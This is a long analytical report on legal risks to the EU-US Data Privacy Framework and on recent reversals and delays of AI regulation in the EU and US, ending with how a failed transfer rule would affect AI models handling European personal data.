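The court had also found that Europeans had no proper remedy. The order and a regulation from the Attorney General therefore created the Data Protection Review Court, which hears complaints about surveillance but is part of the Justice Department rather than the judiciary.

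### A complaint to the Review Court

Suppose the employee in Munich suspects that a US intelligence agency has read her payroll data. Her complaint would go through these steps:

1. She complains to her data protection authority at home. She doesn't have to show that an agency collected her data, which she could hardly know. The authority checks her identity, and the complaint goes to Washington through the secretariat of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).
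2. A civil liberties officer in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence investigates. The officer can see classified records and can order an agency to correct a violation, for example by deleting data. The order binds the agency.
3. The employee receives a standard reply. It tells her that the officer either found no violation or ordered a correction, but not which of the two happened or whether any agency had her data.
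4. She has 60 days to ask for a review. Three judges from outside the government take the case and choose a special advocate, who has a security clearance and argues for her interests. The advocate can't tell her what is in the secret file.
5. The judges confirm the officer's decision or replace it with their own, which also binds the agencies. She gets the same kind of standard reply as before.

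This is a real improvement on Privacy Shield's Ombudsperson, who could not issue binding orders. But the employee never finds out whether her complaint achieved anything. To complain at all, she also has to suspect that she is under surveillance, and most people under surveillance do not suspect it.

### Why the General Court upheld it

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, sued in his own name as a user of online services that send his data to the United States. The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025.

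Latombe called the Review Court a para-judicial body that depended on the executive. The General Court disagreed, according to *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* (Pingen and Wahl, 2025). The Attorney General appoints the Review Court's judges only after consulting the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US watchdog for counterterrorism and surveillance programmes, and can dismiss them only for cause. Neither the Attorney General nor the agencies may improperly influence their work. The General Court also accepted that an executive order, rather than a statute, had created the Review Court. EU law requires essentially equivalent protection, and the General Court thought a different kind of institution could provide it.

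Latombe also objected that US agencies may collect data in bulk while it is in transit from Europe without a court's prior approval. In its 2020 judgment, the Court of Justice had criticized the lack of judicial review of this collection. The General Court read that judgment as requiring review afterwards rather than prior approval, and found that the Review Court could provide it.

His last argument concerned decisions made entirely by software, such as a refusal of credit. The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions when the effects are serious, and US law has no general equivalent. According to Nash, the General Court replied that the GDPR often continues to bind the company that holds the data, and that where it does not, US laws on credit, housing, employment and insurance cover most of the decisions that matter. The judges accepted that some decisions are covered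 by neither, but thought there were too few of them to make US protection inadequate as a whole.

The General Court considered only the law and facts as they stood in July 2023, as WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* points out. It therefore took no account of events in Washington since President Trump returned to office. The court noted that the Commission must keep monitoring US law and can suspend, amend or repeal its decision if the safeguards weaken.

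*The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework* (Allioui, 2025) criticises this cut-off date because the Court of Justice has held that later events count. The difference may arise because the earlier cases began as questions from an Irish court, whereas Latombe asked the General Court directly to annul a decision. Nash explains that in such an action the judges examine whether the decision was lawful when the Commission adopted it.

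Allioui also finds the General Court less demanding than the Court of Justice on substance, because it relied mainly on the European Court of Human Rights, which leaves governments more room on national security. Privacy groups, whose reactions Pingen and Wahl summarise, objected that the General Court trusted written guarantees of independence, whereas the Court of Justice had examined how such guarantees worked in practice when it ruled on Poland's judges.

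### The appeal

Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) sets out his four grounds:

- The rules for appointing and dismissing the Review Court's judges do not make them independent.
- The Charter requires a tribunal "previously established by law", and an executive order does not meet that requirement, however good its content.
- US agencies need no prior approval from a court or independent authority to collect Europeans' data in bulk.
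- The president can secretly change the aims for which the agencies may do so.

The ground about the executive order seems the most dangerous for the framework, because the White House could not fix it with a new promise. If the Court of Justice agrees with Latombe, the United States would need a statute to create an acceptable tribunal, and Congress has not passed one in the decade since Safe Harbor fell. But the General Court's answer has some force, because the Court of Justice has always said that a foreign country may use different means from the EU's, as long as they work.

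Ireland and the United States are parties to the appeal alongside the Commission. Newman (2026) reports in *Microsoft allowed to intervene in EU-US data transfer framework appeal* that Microsoft joined in June 2026 to support the Commission, after arguing that an unfavourable ruling would change its legal position. It can now file written arguments and take part in hearings. Two Microsoft lawyers, Palmer and Benn (2026), argue in *Protecting privacy as a fundamental right while supporting transatlantic data flows* that the Review Court and the other new US measures provide equivalent protection. They acknowledge that Microsoft has a commercial interest, because the company and its business customers use the framework to send data to US suppliers.

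The Court of Justice may never reach these arguments. Someone who sues directly to annul an EU decision must show that it affects them closely enough, and the General Court left open whether Latombe had done so. Nash thinks the Court of Justice might find that Latombe had not. The framework would then survive without a ruling on its merits, and someone else could challenge it later.

### The American institutions in late 2026

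The Commission's decision relies on several US institutions and laws, and most of them have changed since 2023 or depend on one official's choice.

| Institution or law | Role | Condition in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | Enforces companies' privacy promises | Keeps its powers, but the president can dismiss its members at will |
| Executive Order 14086 | Limits surveillance and provides for the Review Court | In force, but any president can revoke it |
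| Data Protection Review Court | Hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance | Its judges' protection depends on the order and on a Justice Department regulation |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Advises on the choice of judges and reviews how the complaint system works | Had no quorum in November 2025; litigation over dismissed members continued a year later |
| Section 702 | Lets agencies compel US providers to hand over foreigners' communications | Lapsed in June 2026, but collection can continue until March 2027 |

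The oversight board lost its quorum after Trump dismissed its Democratic members early in his second term. Nash counts three dismissals, while James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, refers to two members fired without cause. Without a quorum, the board probably can't open new investigations. The Review Court can keep working with its existing judges, but they serve fixed terms. The General Court treated consultation with the board as one guarantee of the judges' independence, and an Attorney General who appoints new judges while the board can't function would weaken it.

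The executive order has so far survived. Trump revoked more than 80 executive orders on the first day of his second term but left this one in place. Nash considers revocation unlikely unless a president wants to end the arrangement with the EU, because revoking it would raise costs for American companies. That prediction is reasonable when trade relations are normal, but it is less reassuring if the US and the EU are in a wider dispute and the White House is looking for leverage.

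### The lapse of Section 702

Congress had not renewed Section 702 by 4 December 2026, when *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* appeared. The heads of the intelligence community and the Justice Department had asked for renewal in November. Some members hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, but by 18 November negotiators had not decided whether to include it.

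Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that leading Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew the powers before a new Congress takes office in January. Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates opposed any renewal before then without major reforms.

The lapse could help protect European data. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that when the current authorisation expires, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target and will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In 2020 the Court of Justice objected that the US court approved only whole programmes under Section 702 and did not check individual targets. If Congress does nothing, that objection will lose most of its force in 2027.

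However, two senior Republican senators asked the administration in June to draft an executive order that would fill the gap if necessary. Such an order probably could not force US companies to cooperate, but agencies could rely more on collecting data directly, without a court's prior approval. Data exporters could then have less to fear from compelled cooperation but more to fear from direct collection.

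Europeans also can't see how well the existing limits work. The US surveillance court's ruling of 17 March 2026, which renewed collection for a year, is still secret. The legal deadline for publishing it passed on 13 September, and on 24 November the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a Washington privacy group, sued for its release (Rijo, 2026, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*). A US senator says the court "found major compliance problems". If true, this would bear directly on whether the executive order restrains the agencies in practice.

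### Does the FTC have to be independent?

The largest change came on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had removed Rebecca Kelly Slaughter from the FTC because her work did not fit the administration's priorities, although under the law a president could dismiss commissioners only if they were inefficient, neglected their duties or committed misconduct in the job. The Court held that this protection violates the separation of powers, and overruled a precedent from 1935.

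The EU's treaties and Charter require an independent authority to supervise data protection. The GDPR also requires the Commission to consider whether a foreign country has independent and effective supervisory authorities. noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) counts 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision on the DPF. The group concluded on the day of the ruling that the framework had collapsed, and called on the Commission to withdraw it in an orderly way.

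The EU's data protection authorities asked for much less. In a letter of 31 July, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, EDPB chair Talus (2026) alerted the Commission to the ruling and noted that the Commission's decision expressly mentions the FTC's independence and the old limits on dismissal. Talus asked the Commission to assess how the judgment affects the framework and to share the results promptly (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *EU Commission Is Asked to Reassess the EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*), but did not ask for the framework's suspension, as PPC Land's *EDPB puts EU-US data pact in doubt* stresses.

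*EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that officials from both sides defended the framework at a privacy conference in November. Alex Greenstein, who directs the DPF at the US Commerce Department, saw no practical effect from the litigation. He said the FTC can still enforce companies' public promises, and its existing orders and written commitments to the Commission still stand. He added that few complaints reach the FTC because the company, an independent dispute body and an arbitration panel can all deal with them first. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission largely agreed, but described the matter as under "ongoing assessment".

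Greenstein's answer addresses the FTC's powers, but the critics object to its loss of independence. A commissioner who can lose the job for displeasing the president has a reason to avoid cases against companies the president favours, even if the law still allows such cases. His point about earlier steps is better, though those steps work partly because companies know the FTC can act if they fail.

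The text of EU law supports the critics, but they have no ruling on this question, and the Court of Justice did not base either of its earlier judgments on the FTC's lack of independence. It could decide that a foreign enforcer needs the same protection from politicians as a European one, and its own record supports that stricter view. It could also decide that effective enforcement is enough, which the General Court's flexible approach to the Review Court supports.

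Some critics also thought that *Slaughter* undermined the Review Court, because its judges too can be dismissed only for cause. Propp and Swire disagree in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress*. The Supreme Court ruled on a limit that Congress had imposed on the president, whereas the executive branch made its own promise not to dismiss the Review Court's judges at will, so the ruling doesn't strike down that promise. But the executive branch can also change its own promise, and this weakness existed before *Slaughter*.

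### Would standard contractual clauses survive?

Companies that lose the DPF would turn first to standard contractual clauses (SCCs), as they did in 2015 and 2020. At the November conference, Klingvall said that *Slaughter* mainly concerns the framework's commercial side and does not affect the other transfer tools, because those "rely on the oversight and enforcement by other institutions".

She is right about that judgment. If the German employer sends its payroll file under SCCs, the FTC's independence makes little difference, because European regulators and courts can enforce the promises that the employer and the payroll firm make in the contract.

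But Latombe's appeal concerns surveillance and remedies, where SCCs depend on the same US safeguards as the DPF. The executive order's limits and the Review Court cover data from the EU whichever transfer tool the exporter uses. This has made the employer's transfer impact assessment much easier since 2023, because the employer can cite the Commission's finding, after examining US surveillance law, that the protection is adequate. If the Court of Justice rejected that finding, the employer would be back where it was in July 2020, with a valid contract but no good answer about what US agencies can do with the file.

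How much trouble companies would have with their fallback therefore depends on why the framework fails:

| Event | Effect on the DPF | Effect on SCCs |
|---|---|---|
| Court of Justice rules that the FTC is not independent enough | Invalid at once, unless the court allows a delay | Small |
| Court of Justice finds the Review Court or the surveillance limits inadequate | Invalid at once, unless the court allows a delay | Exporters lose the main support for their assessments |
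| A president revokes Executive Order 14086 | Formally in force until the Commission or the court acts | Exporters must reassess immediately |
| The Commission repeals its decision | Ends when the Commission chooses | Depends on the Commission's reasons |

If the order were revoked, a company on the DPF list could go on receiving data under an adequacy decision that no longer described US law, because only the Commission or the Court of Justice can remove the decision. A company that used SCCs would have to reconsider its transfers immediately, even though it had done the more careful paperwork.

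An invalidation could also make past transfers more expensive. Bindl's €400 award over the Commission's Facebook sign-in link is now part of two joined appeals, in which Meta has intervened to support the Commission. According to *Meta joins EU data transfer appeals that could set precedent* (Tar, 2025), a Court of Justice ruling confirming the Commission's liability may help people who claim compensation for other transfers made between July 2020 and July 2023. Companies without a valid legal basis after another invalidation could face similar claims.

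### How soon could it fall?

The Commission could end the framework itself, but Skadden's *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) considers this unlikely, because the Commission has repeatedly found US protection adequate despite objections from regulators and courts. The Commission also left Safe Harbor in force after criticising it in 2013. A repeal by the Commission would be easier on companies than a court ruling, because the Commission could announce it months ahead, whereas the Court of Justice might again allow no grace period.

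Latombe's appeal to the Court of Justice could bring a ruling sooner than any other case, but it may not be the most serious threat to the framework. It was still pending in November 2026, just over a year after he filed it. Latombe does not mention the FTC in any of his four grounds, and the court may confine itself to the facts of July 2023, as the General Court did. It could therefore uphold the framework without examining the changes of 2025 and 2026.

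Schrems plans to test them. He announced a new challenge within days of the *Slaughter* ruling, Rath (2026) reports in *Datentransfers in die USA*. His lawyers were drafting it in August but had not filed it by 19 November. Nash expects such a challenge to begin with a complaint to a national data protection authority. A national court could then refer questions to the Court of Justice, which could consider everything that has happened since 2023, including the dismissals at the oversight board.

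The Court of Justice took about 15 months to answer the Irish court's questions about Safe Harbor and 26 months to answer those about Privacy Shield, not counting the national proceedings. A new challenge filed in early 2027 is therefore unlikely to produce a final ruling before the second half of 2028.

Companies have kept joining the framework while its legal position has got worse. Allioui put the number of certified US companies at more than 2,800 in October 2025, and the Commerce Department counted over 3,700 participants in November 2026. That is an increase of about a third, although membership remains well below Privacy Shield's 5,380. Joining makes sense for a company that treats the DPF as an inexpensive convenience and keeps another transfer mechanism ready, but a company without one faces the same risk as in 2015 and 2020.

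## Which AI rules have been reversed, and how?

Since January 2025, President Trump has dropped two federal AI rules, a court has struck down state laws on deepfakes, and legislatures in Brussels and Colorado have postponed duties shortly before they were due to apply. The US government is also trying to override state AI laws. Most of these reversals removed or delayed a duty, so they wasted some companies' preparations but did not make anyone's conduct unlawful. When Privacy Shield was struck down, companies lost a permission, and those without another legal basis had to stop transferring personal data from the EU to the US. AI law contains a few permissions that could be lost in the same way.

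### The main AI laws

The EU's AI Act, the broadest of these laws, entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few practices, such as certain forms of social scoring, and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. Some other systems, such as chatbots, mainly have to disclose that they are AI, and most of the rest are unregulated by the Act. A system is high-risk if it serves as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a lift, or if its purpose is on a list that includes recruitment and credit scoring. An AI system that the German employer used to sort job applications would normally be high-risk.

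The Act also covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers must document these models, adopt copyright policies and publish summaries of the training content. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

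The United States has no comparable federal law. Three states regulate the developers of the most advanced models:

- **California's SB 53** has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers.
- **New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027. A November 2026 summary by the news site The Paypers says that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.
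- **Illinois's SB 315** also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

Colorado regulated the use of AI in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. Its law has been reversed more often than any of the others.

### Revocation by the executive

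President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on AI in October 2023. Most of it gave tasks to federal agencies, but it also required some companies to report to the Commerce Department. Developers of the largest models had to report their training plans, their safety tests and how they protected their model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which can be copied like any file). Companies with very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations.

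Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, with immediate effect. Companies had no formal notice, but the Republican Party's platform had promised the repeal six months earlier. Developers that had filed reports under the order had done nothing wrong and could stop filing them. Three days later, Executive Order 14179 required agencies to review what they had done under the old order and undo anything that hindered American leadership in AI. It did not require developers to report anything. California's SB 53 has since filled part of that gap, although developers report incidents to the state, not the federal government.

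The AI Diffusion Rule would have had more effect on where companies build data centres. The Commerce Department issued it in January 2025, a week before Biden left office, and companies were due to comply with most of it from 15 May. It would have let the United States and 18 allies, including Germany and France, buy advanced AI chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could have bought almost none. Most other countries, including EU members such as Poland and Portugal, would have faced limits.

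A US cloud company needed special approval to build at scale in these restricted countries. With that approval, it had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could place at most a quarter outside the allied group, with no more than 7% in any one of those countries.

Such a company, running the equivalent of a million advanced chips, could have put no more than 70,000 of them in Poland but several times as many in Germany. Either site would have met a promise to keep data in the EU, so US export rules would have influenced the choice more than European privacy law.

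On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind and replace it. Nobody became liable for following the limits or for ignoring them in their plans, but a company that had already moved a planned data centre from Warsaw to Frankfurt could not recover the cost. The older controls on chip exports stayed in place, and the administration negotiated large chip sales with individual governments, starting in the Gulf that week.

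### Delay by the legislature

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply to recruitment systems and other listed uses on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending the Act, including when these rules would apply. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that Parliament and the member states were expected to agree in late April, but a dispute over AI in regulated products delayed the agreement.

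They adopted the final law in June and signed it on 8 July. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The rules for the listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. The rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of one year.

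Companies therefore had more than eight months' warning that a delay was likely, but the delay became law only six days before the deadline. The German employer's software supplier had to decide in the spring whether to pay for compliance work that it might not need until late 2027. If the final vote had slipped by a few weeks, the duties would have applied in August, and a supplier that had stopped preparing would have been in breach. In the end, waiting cost less, as it had for most companies that kept sending data to the United States after 2020.

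The delay happened because the support companies needed was not ready. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute this to late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies for standards by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August. The bodies missed both dates, according to an October 2026 update to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). By then they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the others.

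The Omnibus also made permanent changes. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough. They only have to take measures that support this. The delay also lets more systems avoid the high-risk duties. If a supplier lawfully sells the first copy of a recruitment system before December 2027, it can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Suppliers now have 16 more months to bring such systems to market.

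Other duties went ahead or were expanded. Chatbots have had to identify themselves as AI since 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems already generated images or text got four extra months to add machine-readable marks to the output. The legislators also banned AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing either. Those bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

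Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only gave itself more time. Raposo thinks the high-risk rules demand too much, so the criticism is partly about their content. But the point about time holds even for someone who supports the rules, because most of the standards whose absence caused the delay are still missing, and the dates could move again.

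Colorado also postponed its AI law, then repealed it before it ever applied. The Colorado AI Act, passed in 2024, would have required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination", for example in hiring. It was due to apply in February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026. LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) reports that the state repealed the Act on 14 May 2026 and replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189.

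The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026), it focuses less on the technology and more on the results AI systems produce. But companies still don't know all the details. Colorado's attorney general published interim draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October.

At that hearing, business groups asked for more time. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that companies should have at least twelve months after the final rules appear. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw replied that such a statement doesn't bind later enforcement decisions and gives companies nothing definite to plan around.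 This objection is fair, even though the Chamber lobbies for lighter rules.

### Preemption

In US law, preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. Congress can preempt state laws expressly in a statute. Courts can also find that a federal statute preempts a state law by implication, because a company can't obey both or because the state law obstructs the federal one. A president can't preempt a state law by executive order, but can tell federal agencies to look for conflicts and government lawyers to sue.

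In December 2025, Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and asked for a proposal to Congress for a federal law that would displace conflicting state ones. The order also gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) 90 days to explain when the FTC Act displaces state laws that make developers change truthful AI output. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority Is Limited* notes that the order gave only one example of such a law, Colorado's.

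The FTC published a proposed policy statement on 1 July 2026, more than three months late. The commissioners, whom the president can now dismiss at will, approved it by two votes to none, and the FTC (2026) took comments until 31 July. It does not appear to have adopted a final version since. Its argument runs as follows:

1. People reasonably expect an AI system to aim for truth and accuracy.
2. A state law exposes a developer to liability if customers use its system in ways that lead to discriminatory outcomes.
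3. To avoid liability, the developer steers the system towards another goal, such as more equal outcomes between groups, and does not tell users.
4. That deceives consumers and violates Section 5 of the FTC Act. Compliance with state law is no excuse.
5. A state law that requires such deception conflicts with federal law and is invalid to that extent.

Colorado had already repealed its ban on algorithmic discrimination when the FTC published its proposed AI policy. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*, the FTC sees the same fault in the ban's replacement, because AI companies could still be liable for discriminatory outcomes that their customers cause.

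The argument is weakest in moving from the third step to the fifth. Even if a state law pushes a developer to steer its model, the developer can avoid deceiving users by telling them. The International Center for Law & Economics, which is often sceptical of regulation, told the FTC that it knew of no state AI law that makes it impossible to also obey the FTC Act. Tech Policy Press also disputes whether such steering makes a model less accurate. Colorado could argue that its original law required developers to stop models from repeating distortions in old hiring or lending decisions.

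The method has also drawn objections. EPIC (2026), a Washington privacy group, says that preemption has to come from legislation. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, points out that none of the FTC's AI cases appears to have led to a decision on the merits, so the agency has no settled law on AI to summarise. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) explains that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can give. It can influence whom the FTC sues, but courts don't have to follow it.

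Trump's executive order has had more effect through litigation. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's original law in April 2026, and the Justice Department supported the suit, News From The States reports. The legislature replaced the law about a month later. The lawsuit probably added pressure, but legislators already had doubts about the law and had postponed it in August 2025, four months before the order.

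The lawsuit's effect on the replacement is less clear. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, wrote in October that enforcement was suspended. But on 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still described 1 January 2027 as the compliance deadline. Business groups also fought over the date at the October hearing, which suggests that it still mattered. A company with customers in Colorado should prepare for January.

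The order has not stopped other states from legislating. Illinois enacted SB 315 seven months after Trump signed the order. California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, so a company that dropped its Colorado preparations in May might need to do some of the same work for California.

### Invalidation by a court

Courts have struck down state rules on deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, audio or video. In September 2024 California passed two laws on election deepfakes. AB 2839, which took effect immediately, prohibited people from knowingly spreading certain deceptive content about candidates. AB 2655 required large online platforms to remove or label such content.

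Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued immediately. Within about two weeks, John Mendez, a federal judge in Sacramento, blocked most of AB 2839. In August 2025 he ruled against both laws. He found that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment because it suppressed too much lawful speech, including satire, and that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, a federal statute that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. AB 2655 was therefore another case of preemption, though by a statute rather than a policy statement.

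Nobody had to undo anything once AB 2839 was no longer in force. People who had held back a video because of the law could now publish it, and platforms that had prepared to remove deepfakes could still do so under their own policies. Candidates could still use older remedies, such as suing for defamation.

A similar dispute concerns "nudify" tools, which produce fake nude pictures of real people. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that xAI has challenged Minnesota's ban on them with the Justice Department's support, and that a federal judge was considering in August whether to block the ban. Even if xAI wins, the EU's new ban will still apply to tools it offers in Europe.

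### Losing a duty or losing a permission

The table compares these reversals with the loss of Privacy Shield.

| Reversal | Warning | Could companies carry on as before? | What filled the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (January 2025) | Campaign promise, but no formal notice | Yes | Later, California's SB 53 in part |
| AI Diffusion Rule (May 2025) | Two days before the compliance date | Yes | Older export controls and deals with individual governments |
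| California's deepfake laws (August 2025) | Injunction against AB 2839 ten months before the final ruling | Yes | Defamation law and platforms' own policies |
| Colorado AI Act (May 2026) | Less than seven weeks before it was due to apply | Yes | A narrower law from January 2027 |
| EU high-risk rules (July 2026) | Eight months from the proposal, six days from the final law | Yes | Privacy and discrimination law, until the new dates |
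| Preemption of state AI laws (proposed July 2026) | Executive order in December 2025 | Yes, but the FTC may treat undisclosed steering as deception | State laws still apply |
| Privacy Shield (July 2020) | Years of criticism, but no grace period | Only with another legal basis | Standard contractual clauses (SCCs), with an assessment |

The reversals had different effects because the underlying law differs. EU law prohibits transfers of personal data abroad without a legal basis, so exporters that had relied on Privacy Shield needed another basis or had to stop their transfers. US law generally lets companies develop and sell AI unless a rule restricts it, so developers could keep or drop their safety tests after Executive Order 14110 was revoked.

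Dropping or delaying a duty also does harm, but to different people. Companies that prepared early paid for work their slower competitors avoided. The people the rule was meant to protect lose more. A job applicant in Munich will wait 16 months longer for the AI Act's safeguards on recruitment software, and she has no say in whether the employer introduces them voluntarily.

A duty can also come back, as it did in Colorado, and companies that threw away their preparations then have to start again. A postponement is quite different from a repeal, so a supplier that has until December 2027 to document its recruitment system would be unwise to delete the documents it wrote for August 2026.

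### Which AI permissions could fail?

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that it now needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China. Nvidia had designed the chip to stay within US export limits so that it could sell it there without one. Earlier sales remained lawful, but Nvidia had to stop shipping and took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. In July the government said it would grant licences after all. Like companies that relied on Privacy Shield, Nvidia had built a business on a permission that the authorities could withdraw with immediate effect.

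The AI Act's permission to use sensitive data for detecting and correcting bias resembles a transfer rule even more closely. To find out whether a recruitment system disadvantages an ethnic group, an employer needs to know which applicants belong to it, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits companies from processing data on ethnic origin. The AI Act's exception to this prohibition originally covered only providers of high-risk systems, and the Omnibus extended it to the companies that use them and to other AI systems. The processing must be strictly necessary and subject to safeguards.

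If the Court of Justice found that this exception violated the EU's Charter, the employer would immediately have to stop or find another legal basis, such as the applicants' explicit consent. The case could start as Schrems's did, with one applicant's complaint to a data protection authority. But the exception is better protected than Privacy Shield was, because its safeguards are in EU law. If the court found them too weak, the EU could strengthen them without asking a foreign government to change its surveillance.

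Technical standards create another kind of permission. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and listed in the Official Journal. If a high-risk system meets one, the law presumes that it meets the corresponding requirements (a "presumption of conformity"). The Commission can withdraw a standard from the list, and the EU's courts can review its decision to list one.

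For most systems, losing the presumption would be a manageable problem. The supplier of the recruitment system would have to prove in another way that it met the requirements, and it might well succeed, because the system itself would not have changed. An exporter with no basis for a transfer doesn't have that option. Providers of biometric systems, such as those for face recognition, would be more affected, because they may assess their own products only if they apply harmonised standards in full. Without a standard, they need an assessment by an outside body before they can sell new products.

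Codes of practice give less protection than many companies may assume. The Commission presents its code for general-purpose models as comparable to harmonised standards, but the European Parliament's researchers note that only standards bring a presumption of conformity. The Omnibus recitals confirm this, but add that providers should be able to rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate. If that assessment changed, a provider that had followed the code would need other evidence of compliance. Uber was fined even though it, too, had relied on the Commission's view of the law.

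Finally, companies could mistake a claim that federal law preempts a state law for permission to ignore the state law. Suppose a US lender ignores Colorado's new law from January 2027 because the FTC's proposed statement suggests that federal law preempts it. If a court later rejects that argument, the law will have been valid all along, and the state could pursue the lender for every violation since then.

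## What happens to an AI model when a data-transfer rule fails?

If the Court of Justice annulled the Data Privacy Framework, European customers would have to stop sending personal data to AI models in the United States unless they had another legal basis for the transfer. The models could keep running. A provider can delete the prompts and files it received from Europe, but it can't easily remove what a model learned from them. European regulators disagree about whether a model's weights can count as personal data.

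### Where an AI system transfers data

Suppose a French hospital uses a US company's language model to summarise letters about patients for their family doctors. The model runs on servers in Virginia. The hospital sends each letter there in a prompt, the text a user gives the model, and the company keeps prompts and summaries in a log for 30 days. The company has also fine-tuned the model by training it further on 20,000 old letters to teach it the hospital's style.

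Some of these data flows may not legally count as transfers. IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question* explains that, under the EDPB's guidelines, a data flow is a transfer only if it meets three conditions: someone subject to the GDPR sends the data or makes it available, the recipient is a separate controller or processor, and the recipient is outside the European Economic Area.

| Stage | What happens | Is it a transfer? |
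|---|---|---|
| Collecting training data | The US developer copies public web pages | Probably not if it collects them itself; yes if a European company sends them |
| Prompts | The hospital sends a patient's letter to Virginia | Yes |
| Stored logs | The company keeps the letter and the summary | The hospital made the transfer when it sent the letter; storage continues afterwards |
| Remote support | An engineer in the US opens a log kept in Europe | Yes |
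| Fine-tuning | The hospital sends 20,000 old letters as training material | Yes |
| Copying weights | A European company sends a trained model to a US company | Only if the weights contain personal data |

The hospital relies on the DPF for its transfers because the US company has certified itself. It also has a processing contract with the company, and the GDPR separately allows it to use health data to provide medical care. The contract and this legal ground would remain valid if the DPF were invalidated, but the hospital would need standard contractual clauses (SCCs) and a transfer impact assessment to lawfully send the next letter to Virginia. French rules on hosting health data set further limits, with or without the DPF.

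If the court annulled the framework because of US surveillance law, standard contractual clauses might not be enough either, because encryption can't protect letters that the model has to read.

### How quickly the hospital could switch

Within a day, the hospital could stop sending letters and go back to having staff write the summaries. It could also block support staff outside Europe from accessing its systems. If it had already signed standard contractual clauses (SCCs) and completed an assessment that still held after the ruling, it could continue as before. If it had already tested a second model on a European server, its technicians could redirect the prompts there by changing a few settings.

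Without that preparation, the hospital would probably need at least a month. It would have to find a European host or install a model on its own machines, then check the new summaries for medical errors. It could repeat the fine-tuning because it still has the old letters. A public hospital that had to put the contract out to tender would take longer.

The letters that the hospital sent to Virginia before the ruling are probably at less legal risk than any it sends afterwards. The order against Meta covered data already stored in the United States, but only data that Meta had sent unlawfully. The processing contract must also require the company to delete or return the letters when the service ends, and the log would expire after 30 days anyway.

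If an intelligence agency has copied a letter, deleting the original does not remove that copy. If the company used the letters to train its general model, the hospital can't take back what the model learned. A contract that forbids such training therefore protects the hospital better than a promise to delete the files later.

### Are model weights personal data?

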